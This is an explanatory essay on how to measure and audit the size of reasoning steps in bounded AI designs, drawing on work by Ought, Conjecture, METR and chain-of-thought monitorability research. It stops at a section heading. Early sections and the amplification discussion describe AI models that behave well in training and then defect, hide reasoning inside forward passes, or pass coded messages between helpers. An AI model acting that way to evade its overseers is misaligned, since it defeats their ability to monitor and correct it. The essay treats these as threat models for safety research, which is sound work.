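# Measuring and auditing the size of a reasoning step in bounded AI designs

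## What a bounded step is and what a measure of it must do

Most of today's capable AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes down the resulting method, and people mostly can't work it out from the numbers. Some proposals for safer AI accept this and try to keep each stretch of unreadable computation short. The system works in many small learned steps, and between steps it leaves something a person can read, usually text. A bounded step is a stretch of learned computation, limited in size, that starts and ends at a readable point, meaning a point that people or other systems can inspect.

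Limiting the size of a step requires a number to measure it by. That number could be the time a person would need for the same work, the amount of text or computing power the model may use, the number of operations that follow one another before anything readable appears, the amount of text the model can take in, or the tools it can access. These measures are not interchangeable, and the choice between them depends on why the steps were meant to be small.

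### Why anyone wants small steps

Training selects a network by its score, and different internal methods can earn the same score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. Developers reward a program for reaching the door of a maze, and in every training maze the door is red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things collect the same reward. The developers then switch to mazes with blue doors and a few red objects. The second program still navigates well, but it goes to a red object instead of the door.

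Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with networks that run their own search, comparing possible plans against an internal criterion that training happened to produce and no programmer specified. In the worst case, the network behaves well during training as part of such a plan, then stops when circumstances change. They thought the systems of 2019 posed no such danger, and argued from theory, without examples.

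Small steps are supposed to help because a model would need to do some reasoning to plan how to evade its overseers. If each stretch of computation is short, and only text can carry over to the next, the model has less room to do that reasoning unseen. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought argued, roughly, that limiting black-box computation and unreadable intermediate state helps people know what each component is doing. Ought thought hidden aims were most likely where a model can conceal extensive knowledge, such as a whole branch of science that people cannot follow, and judged that risk lower when computation and memory are tightly limited.

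This is a hypothesis with little theory behind it. In *Open question*, an informal post of 2018, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task (a circuit being a fixed arrangement of elementary operations) could still contain an agent with goals of its own. The hope is that a hidden agent needs extra operations, which the smallest circuit would not have. Hubinger and colleagues similarly reasoned that a penalty on running time would push training towards ready-made rules of thumb and away from searching on the spot, while the ability to save and recall information would push in the other direction. But they called their version of the claim a "speculative conjecture", and it has an obvious weakness. For a varied enough set of tasks, the quickest method may be to run a search or a learning procedure on the spot, and what that procedure finds could be harmful. Also,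 a step with a cap on its size is not the smallest possible circuit for its task, and a generous cap on an easy task leaves plenty of room for other computation.

Steven Byrnes doubts the idea for a different reason. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* he considers schemes in which an AI prints out each proposed action for people to check. He argues that treating the printouts as a full account of what the AI is doing mixes up "a plan and a hope". If the unseen processing behind each printout were small, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal, but he would doubt that the system could do much useful work. The dispute is therefore partly about whether any step is both small enough to reassure and large enough to be useful, and settling it requires a way to measure the size of a step.

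The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports a milder form of the idea. It advises developers to prefer, all else equal, designs that need written text for long reasoning, at least until researchers have other ways of seeing as much of what goes on inside a model.

### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network on the result, repeating this until the answer is complete.

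Inside a pass, the computation goes through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layers below. Many calculations run in parallel within a layer, so a single pass can contain an enormous amount of arithmetic but only a limited number of operations that have to wait for one another. Reading forty pages at once is mostly parallel work, while working out what follows from clause 12, given how clause 9 affects clause 4, is serial. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases its approach on this difference between parallel and serial work.

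A model needs to write to do long serial work. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, results from the upper layers return to the lower layers only through the token that each pass produces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of dependent reasoning must at some point go through the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and describes that text as working memory. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares writing this text to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem.

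The architecture makes the text necessary for hard problems but does not guarantee that it is honest or complete. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to understand a chain of thought by default, because the model learned to use words from human writing, but they allow that the visible text could look harmless while incriminating reasoning stays inside the forward passes. They also separate tasks on which a model has to reason in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to. The limited depth of a pass helps an overseer only in the first case.

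People rarely use a model one pass at a time. They usually make a call, which means sending the model some text and getting a finished piece of text back. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory from one call to the next. The model can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out. That software, called the harness, also supplies the model's input, carries information between calls and ends the run. The model and harness together make an agent. (Some people use "scaffold" for part or all of the harness.) Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing an agent always means testing the harness and model working together.

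### One task, three sizes of step

Suppose the owner of a small firm gives an agent a forty-page supply contract and asks for a summary and a draft reply to the supplier. The numbers below are invented, but their proportions are realistic.

At the smallest scale, a step is one forward pass. For example, if the text so far ends "either party may terminate on ninety", the next pass produces "days". Nobody sees what happens inside that pass, but it is short, and people can read its output immediately afterward.

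A step could also be a single call to the model. The harness sends the contract with an instruction to summarise it, and the model writes 3,000 tokens of chain of thought and a 600-token summary, which takes 3,600 forward passes. Whether these count as 3,600 tiny steps or one large one depends on whether the overseer can read the chain of thought and has reason to rely on it. If so, every token is a readable point. If the developer hides the chain of thought, or its words have drifted from their ordinary meanings, the first readable thing after the contract is the summary.

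A step could also be the whole job. The harness makes twenty calls, in which the agent searches old emails, compares delivery terms, and drafts and redrafts a reply. At the same length per call, that comes to 72,000 passes, and the owner looks only at the summary and the finished reply. Byrnes describes a version of process-based supervision, due to Holden Karnofsky, under which this would be acceptable. An AI could brainstorm for five hours with no human able to see any of it, then propose one email. The brainstorm would still count as a single supervised step, provided the AI had no contact with the outside world during that time.

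So a developer who promises small steps could be right or wrong by a factor of 72,000 about the same afternoon's work, depending on which points count as readable, even if everyone is honest. A claim about step size means little without a statement of where the readable points are and why they count as readable.

### Four questions for any measure

Policy researchers have faced a similar problem in measuring the computing power used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) assesses "effective compute", a measure tied to the finished model's performance, by how easily it can be circumvented, whether it can be known before development, and whether outsiders can verify it. On these grounds, the paper recommends against using effective compute in regulation. Measures of step size need much the same assessment, and four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

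The hardest requirement is validity, which means that the number rises and falls with the amount of reasoning that nobody sees. A measure has a validity gap when it can stay within its limit while the unseen reasoning grows. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) deliberately accept such a gap in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the dependent operations between readable points, and they decide what is readable from how developers built the model and first trained it. Ordinary later training leaves their number unchanged, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. In return, a developer can settle the number before training starts, and they describe the result as a good but imperfect proxy. Even a perfect measure of unseen reasoning would not measure danger, since, as Korbak and colleagues point out, some harmful actions may take very little reasoning.

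A measure is reliable if two competent people who use it on the same system get the same number. They could disagree even about how many layers there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation operation, which rescales the numbers, is a layer of its own or part of its neighbour. Disagreements about which points are readable have larger effects. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a model that produces text by refining it over repeated rounds with the corresponding ordinary model, whose depth has an estimated upper bound of 21,235 operations. If what passes from one round to the next counts as readable, DiffusionGemma's bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times as deep. If it does not, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times as deep. DiffusionGemma's two bounds differ only because of this judgement about what people can read.

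Enforcement means keeping a step within its limit while the system runs. A harness can cut a model off after 500 tokens or refuse it a tool. Depth needs no runtime cutoff in a conventional model because the architecture fixes the maximum for each pass in advance, so the operator only has to be sure which model is running and how. A limit on human completion time can't be enforced directly. The operator has to translate, for example, ten minutes of a person's work into something a machine can count, and the translation may be wrong.

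A measure must also let someone outside the developer confirm that the limit holds. For most commercial systems, outsiders see neither the architecture nor the full record of calls. When worries arose in September 2026 about the depth of OpenAI's Astra model, the company's public evidence was a single figure from its chief scientist, as Hashim reported. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that independent evaluators could verify such figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. That would be much better than an announcement alone, though it would rely on what people report rather than on a technical measurement.

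### What a step gets and what it can do with it

A limit on an AI step can apply to its allowance or to the system's ability, and people easily confuse the two. An allowance is what the step gets, such as tokens, computing power, depth, context or tools. A limit on ability concerns the hardest thing the system can do within one step, whatever it gets. A chess master and a beginner who each have ten seconds for a move have the same allowance, but they will play very different moves because their abilities differ. Ought's proposal to restrict black-box computation is about allowances. The AI company Conjecture's proposal for "Cognitive Emulation" is about ability, since it hopes to keep a system's capabilities within a human-like range. Human completion time can be either kind of limit, because "ten minutes" may describe how long a helper gets to work or how hard a problem the machine can solve.

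A model's allowance is loosely connected to its ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results from complexity theory showing that, under widely believed assumptions, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, including a general form of planning. An allowance can therefore limit ability. But these results describe what happens as problems grow indefinitely, so we can't use them to determine how much planning a given model can do in one pass over one contract. Tests of ability provide only a lower bound, because a model that did badly may have been capable of more than the testers got it to do.

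People who want to base a safety argument on readable reasoning have mostly asked for both a cap on depth and tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evidence that models cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone, which a cap on depth does not provide by itself. Sheffield and colleagues present their depth measure as a complement to tests without a chain of thought. Redwood Research proposes that companies also track whether a new design raises a model's ability without a chain of thought disproportionately to its overall ability, using models fine-tuned on similar tasks so that the tests show what they can do. A developer could keep the same token limit on the contract summary for years, with no chain of thought allowed, and each new model might still do more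 unseen reasoning within that limit than the last.

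## Ought's timed helpers and Conjecture's human-like steps

A person's working time seems a steadier unit for measuring a reasoning step than a model's tokens, because people change little from year to year. Two designs based their limits on people. In experiments from 2018 to 2020, Ought limited each helper to a short time, or later a small amount of text, for one part of a problem. Conjecture's cognitive emulation, announced in 2023, set no time limit and aimed to keep a system's abilities roughly human.

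### Helpers who never see the whole problem

Paul Christiano's amplification proposal starts with a person, or a model that imitates one, who can answer simple questions. That person splits a hard question among assistants, who are all copies of that person. Developers then train a new model to imitate the group's answers, use that model as the assistant in another group, and repeat. Christiano's stated goal, which appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, was to build weak agents that do no troublesome optimisation internally and combine them into a more capable system without introducing such optimisation.

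The proposal depends on people being able to split hard thinking into parts that make sense on their own, which Ought called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer, and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the tree contains 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a working year. Limiting each worker's time therefore doesn't limit the total amount of thinking in the tree.

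The fifteen-minute limit was only an illustration. Yudkowsky discussed copies that run for at most one day in total, others discussed a limit of one hour, and Ought's own trials used both ten-minute and 90-second limits. The longest of these limits is 960 times the shortest.

### Ten minutes at a time

From September to November 2018, Ought ran relay programming trials based on an idea from the researcher Buck Shlegeris. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. The player then left, and a new player took over the notes and the unfinished program. Ought (2018) counted 98 people, who made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours and solved four of the problems. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, give slightly higher totals of 103 people and 48 hours.

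The players solved only four of the 40 problems, but the problems got little work. Each received about 70 minutes on average, and a single player working alone would have needed 20 to 90. Fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes, so a lone programmer would probably have failed to solve some of them in the same time. The players also had little practice, averaging about three turns each, and Ought found that people needed several turns to learn to help the next player instead of pushing ahead themselves. Some players could not have solved these puzzles alone. Goldhaber and Evans ran no rigorous comparison with solo work, and they conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

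The individual chains are more informative. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer in three attempts. On Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 players spent nearly seven hours and failed, probably because one wrong line of code remained until the end of the chain. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a large program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

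One participant, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's account, remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole turn. The same participant made good progress on a problem about prime numbers, where the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. That could be done in ten minutes without understanding the larger problem.

Time is an imperfect measure of the size of a reasoning step, even when the helper is a person. A helper given ten minutes may spend nearly all of it on new reasoning or none, depending on how much they have to read first. A shorter limit doesn't reduce the reading, so it leaves less time for new reasoning.

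### From seconds to characters

Ought's other trials used software called Mosaic, which arranged questions in a tree. Each person saw one question and could either answer it or create smaller questions and give them part of the time budget. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the usual limit was 90 seconds per question in the tree. An exam question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought they could solve many or all of the questions with more time.

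The 90-second limit forced people to split up the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought drew the lesson "Limit bandwidth, not time" and became more hopeful about capping how much each person could read and write, for example at 400 characters.

By the following year Ought had also switched to having people split up the job of checking an answer, instead of building one out of small parts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to work out what a critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question set off a similar contest with a new judge. One tree of these contests ran for over two months, with 195 assignments shared among 22 people,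 and never reached an answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

In the next, simpler experiment, experts wrote short arguments about film reviews in advance, with quotations for and against, and each judge assessed a single step without seeing the others. Ought (2020) analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. With the most favourable way of combining the judgments, which Ought chose after seeing the data, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy under another setting was 55%, which is close to guessing. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

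The judges saw only a few hundred characters at a time, yet under one setting Ought blamed the complexity of individual steps in eight of the nine cases where the procedure accepted a false claim. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The four supporting statements looked sufficient, and the judges overlooked the gap between them and the claim. A cap on text therefore also has a validity gap, because a few short sentences can still require a difficult inference.

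### Why an imitator has no clock

Anyone with a watch can check that a person stopped after ten minutes. Amplification then replaces the person with a model trained on the person's answers, and the time limit doesn't carry over to the model. The training examples pair questions with answers but don't fix how much computation the model may use to get from one to the other. The model might produce in a second what took a person ten minutes, or it might do far more unseen work than any person could and give the same answer.

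In an early attempt at automation in 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break estimation questions into smaller ones. For example, one can estimate the number of cells in a frog by finding the volumes of the frog and of a cell, then dividing. Ought reported that the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This score measures only how often the text matched, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the model was doing a minute's or an hour's worth of human thinking.

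The time limit would carry over only if the model worked by simulating a person's brain in detail, since an operator could then, in principle, stop the simulation after ten simulated minutes. Commenters on Goldhaber and Evans's account disagreed about whether to think of the imitator as an uploaded person, and one pointed out that training a model to give the same answers as a person is not the same as uploading anyone. The two would be the same only if a model could not get the answers right without detailed simulation.

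The ten-minute figure had a practical purpose, since it is much easier to collect many examples of people thinking for ten minutes than for ten years. In a 2019 forum discussion of amplification, one participant said the time limit was normally a way to save money, and thought that safety depended more on honesty, meaning that each helper only tries to answer the question it is given and hides nothing in the reply. A limit on running time does not stop helpers from passing coded messages that join many short steps into one long one.

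### Ten minutes against a thousand days

The same discussion also covered whether long thought is just more of what happens in the first ten minutes. If a model has learned to predict the answer a person would give after thinking for ten minutes, could it learn just as easily to predict the answer they would give after 1,000 days?

One participant thought it might, because the model could contain something like a picture of a brain's state that it moves forward in small increments. Going from ten minutes to 1,000 days would then take more increments and more computing, but the model would not need to learn anything new.

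The participant who had stressed honesty replied that a mind working for months gets into states that no ten-minute example contains. Multiplication extends well from small numbers to large ones because the same operations repeat, while a rough curve fitted to a few points is reliable only near those points. Human thought could be like either. If the examples were much shorter and covered only the first instant of thinking, a model trained on them would perhaps learn only to read questions.

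They agreed that the question was empirical and left it open, but they restated it as a search for the shortest period that includes every kind of thinking a mind does in 1,000 days. Either answer is a problem for a step limit measured in minutes. If long thought includes something that short thought lacks, a chain of ten-minute helpers may never do what one person can do in a few years. If it doesn't, a ten-minute limit doesn't rule out any kind of reasoning, including the kinds that worry people.

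The participant who favoured the simulation picture also expected timed examples to make up a tiny fraction of the training data. Most of the rest would be ordinary human writing, some of which took a year's work on one problem. Because language models learn from that writing too, a model that imitates answers people wrote in ten minutes may use methods that took people years to find.

### Conjecture's proposal

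Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) argues that developers gain new abilities by putting more computing power into systems they don't understand, so they can't tell when a system moves from harmless abilities to dangerous ones. People were still discovering what OpenAI's GPT-3 could do long after its release. But society has a lot of experience with human abilities, and its laws assume them. Conjecture therefore wanted "predictably boundable" systems that reason as people do and stay within a human-like range of abilities. A chess program of this kind would be good at chess for the same reasons people are.

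Conjecture wanted to copy the logic of human thought rather than simulate neurons. A component could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it did what a person's reasoning would do and had no hidden effects. Some computation that nobody understood, which Conjecture called "Magic", would remain. Developers would use it as rarely as possible and record where they used it, much as Rust programmers mark code that lacks the usual memory protections.

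Such a record could have become a measure of step size, but as described it is only a count, to which a tiny text classifier would add as much as an enormous language model. Conjecture also proposed testing whether a developer had succeeded by checking that emulations could replace the people in any scheme without much change in how it behaved. That test is useful only once someone has chosen which people to compare the emulations with.

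Conjecture's proposal gives no number for the size of a step, and Conjecture withheld most technical details on the grounds that other companies were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published that July, describes libraries of "human-level AI macros" supported by models trained for specific tasks, with a person kept involved, but doesn't give a step size either. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) next described a unit of work, informally, as anything you could put on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. This description sets no time limit, so the work could take five minutes or a whole summer.

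By then cognitive emulation had become a distant goal. Leahy and Alfour placed it last in a five-phase plan, after basic infrastructure, a language for writing AI-based programs and two phases of scaling up. That same month Conjecture published tutorials on making simple games with its tool Tactics. Connor Leahy, who led the company until 2026, is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

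One commenter on Conjecture's proposal rejected its premise that people know how to run human-level systems safely. The commenter cited corporations, which consist entirely of humans and were then racing to build dangerous AI. Conjecture had claimed a lot of experience in building safe and beneficial systems at the human level, based on people's familiarity with the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well. It did not assume that humans are inherently safe. But familiarity with individuals is weaker evidence about large numbers of human-like systems working together, which a successful version of the design would produce.

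### Confining what a system can do

Supporters of limiting AI abilities made a fuller case in 2025, under the name Bounded AI. They treat each ability as a separate dimension, with a safe region between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, a system is not useful enough to compete with ordinary AI. Above the upper one, it could cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. A system in between would be very strong in one field and weak in others. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is already like this. It has been very useful to biologists and will not take over anything by itself.

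The supporters also pointed to odd gaps in the abilities of general models. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. This is weak support, since nobody had designed those gaps and the supporters themselves said they might not last. A deliberate limit would also have to cover the whole system, because a model can gain abilities when a harness gives it tools and memory. The approach also excludes some of the work people most want from AI, such as automated research on AI safety, which is too poorly understood for anyone to say what a safe limit would be.

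A critic in the comments asked how this differed from corrigibility, the older aim of building AI that accepts correction and shutdown. The reply was that a sufficiently weak system would not need to be fully corrigible. The critic also raised two harder objections. The first was that, with current understanding, it seems difficult to build a system that reasons very well in one field but cannot reason about general matters, such as how to gain power. The second was that even if someone managed it, other developers would keep building stronger systems. The reply to the second was that a useful, safer kind of AI might change how people weigh the risks and benefits, which is possible but gives a competitor little reason to wait.

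Bounded AI doesn't define a unit for a reasoning step either. It calls for a specification of what a system can affect inside and outside its field and how easily people could interrupt it. It allows that these values may not be single numbers. A system could meet such a specification and still do a lot of unreadable reasoning within its field.

### Which human, and with what tools

Christiano's idealised version of amplification is an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Its designer chooses the person and how much time each copy gets. Most of the discussion was about time, but the choice of person matters at least as much. One forum participant doubted that a tree of people with average mathematical ability, each given an hour, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Another replied that the tree could use an excellent mathematician trained for the job. That is a reasonable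 defence of the scheme's power, but such a mathematician can do much more reasoning in an hour, so each step becomes much larger.

The choice is less free once training begins. As another commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's account observed, a developer would need so many examples that they would have to come from many people, and the model would imitate a blend of them. There would then be no single person to time. Conjecture's "human-level" is similarly loose, since it covers both the intern with the sheet of paper and the best scientist in the world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later had to choose actual people when it measured how long tasks take.

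Tools also change how much work fits in a time limit. Ought's thought experiment allowed 15 minutes "using a computer", and the relay players had a shared document and a code editor. In 2018, people could use these tools to look things up, do calculations and write short programs by hand. A player today could paste the whole puzzle into a language model and spend the remaining nine minutes checking the result.

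## METR's time horizon: human completion time for whole tasks

METR measures how long people take to finish a task and how often an AI model succeeds at the same task. It uses these measurements to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the model finishes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures a model's ability, whereas Ought's ten minutes was a limit on how long a human helper could work. METR's work is the best-known attempt to express AI ability in human time, so anyone who wants to define a step as "ten minutes of human work" will probably start from its methods.

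### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

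METR timed the longer tasks using professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the models. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, using an app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The data cover more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

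A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes five minutes and another takes 20, the geometric mean is ten minutes and the ordinary average is 12.5. For 21 tasks METR had no usable successful attempt, so researchers estimated the time from their own quality checks and from similar tasks. A few research tasks had no natural finish, because people were trying to get the best score they could. METR set the length of these tasks at eight hours, and the pass mark was the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours.

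Each model then tried each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run code and commands. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure and ignored how long the model took.

### From success rates to a horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline. If *t* is a task's human time and *p* is the model's chance of success, the curve is

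$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Fitting the curve to the data gives *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two minutes is the same distance along the time axis as going from one hour to two hours.

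The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note that Alexander Barry wrote for METR in March 2026, gives the general formula:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, and raising it to the power 1/*β* must give one fifth, so 1/*β* is about 1.16. The other rows of the table follow from this value.

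| Success rate | Human time of the task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 17 seconds | extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | extrapolation |
| 80% | 12 minutes | assumed |
| 50% | 60 minutes | assumed |
| 20% | 5 hours | calculated from the curve |
| 5% | about 30 hours | extrapolation |
| 1% | about 207 hours | extrapolation |

METR's data can't confirm the extrapolated rows. Thomas Kwa estimated in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

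The logistic curve also fits badly at the easy end, since models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Barry changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a few failures on easy tasks had flattened all of it.

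Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a similar extrapolation from a one-hour horizon and got less than a minute at 99%. It offered this as one reason why AI had not yet taken over most hour-long jobs, many of which need a success rate of 95% or more. The top rows of the table matter to someone delegating work, while the bottom rows matter to someone trying to limit what a model can work out unseen, because even an occasional success could be a problem. On this curve, a model with a 60-minute horizon would still complete 5% of 30-hour tasks.

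A model can be dependable on particular tasks that are longer than its horizon, so its successes on such tasks need not all be luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

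### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. METR (2026) then enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. On these, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. By May 2026, even the enlarged collection was almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

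Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, as of November, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models do less well where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

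Figures from inside companies are lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that METR's horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

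The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's human times are estimates and the tasks differ. But METR's earlier work would lead us to expect a gap like this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unfamiliar situations or limited resources, and each extra point lowered success by about 8%. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least nine. So a company could truthfully describe similar agents as having a three-hour horizon or a 27-hour one, depending on the tasks it chose.

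### A steady trend and shaky numbers

METR publishes wide error bars. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

One reason is that few tasks cover some of the ranges that matter. A critic pointed out in an online forum that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its horizon still came out just below an hour because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours. The critic added that the task topics were public, so a company could train on similar tasks, even by accident, and gain a lot from one or two extra successes. The critic also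 suspected that the logistic curve made the exponential trend almost inevitable.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves produce the same trend. Another commenter noted that the trend is based on six years of models and has appeared in other sets of tasks, so doubts about 14 tasks don't undermine it. These replies are a good defense of the rate of improvement, but a limit on step size depends on the time horizon of one particular model, and the critic's objection still applies to that figure.

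The larger collection of tasks helped only partly. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on just five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed.

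Barry's note examined how much the analysis affects the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives to the usual curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Dropping the publicly available tasks reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and the model generally does well on that type of problem. Barry thought the choice of tasks mattered more than any of these modelling decisions.

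### Whose time counts

METR times people who are good at their jobs but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared contractors with the staff who maintained it. The contractors took five to 18 times as long, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as 50 minutes to three hours of human work. METR recommends treating its times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

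Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and consists largely of METR's peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. He thinks it is hard to draw any substantive conclusion from the benchmark. That is too strong, because the trend has held up in several reanalyses. But he is right that the choice of people matters when human minutes are used as a fixed unit, since the factor of 18 it can introduce is far larger than any other source of error in METR's work.

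Leaving out failed attempts causes a different problem. Only 286 of people's 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but the attempt doesn't affect the recorded time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa defends leaving failures out by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Epoch AI mentions boredom, interruptions and a pay scheme that rewarded people for guessing or giving up early to move on to something that paid better.

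*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models' success rates with those of the people METR timed, instead of with a fixed 50%. GPT-5 was more reliable than those people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its horizon at the 50% threshold. The comparison is fair in principle, but the article accepts that the people had reason to give up early, which made their success rates easier to beat.

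ErnestScribbler's other results follow the same pattern as the dispute over the 14 tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Why a horizon is not a step size

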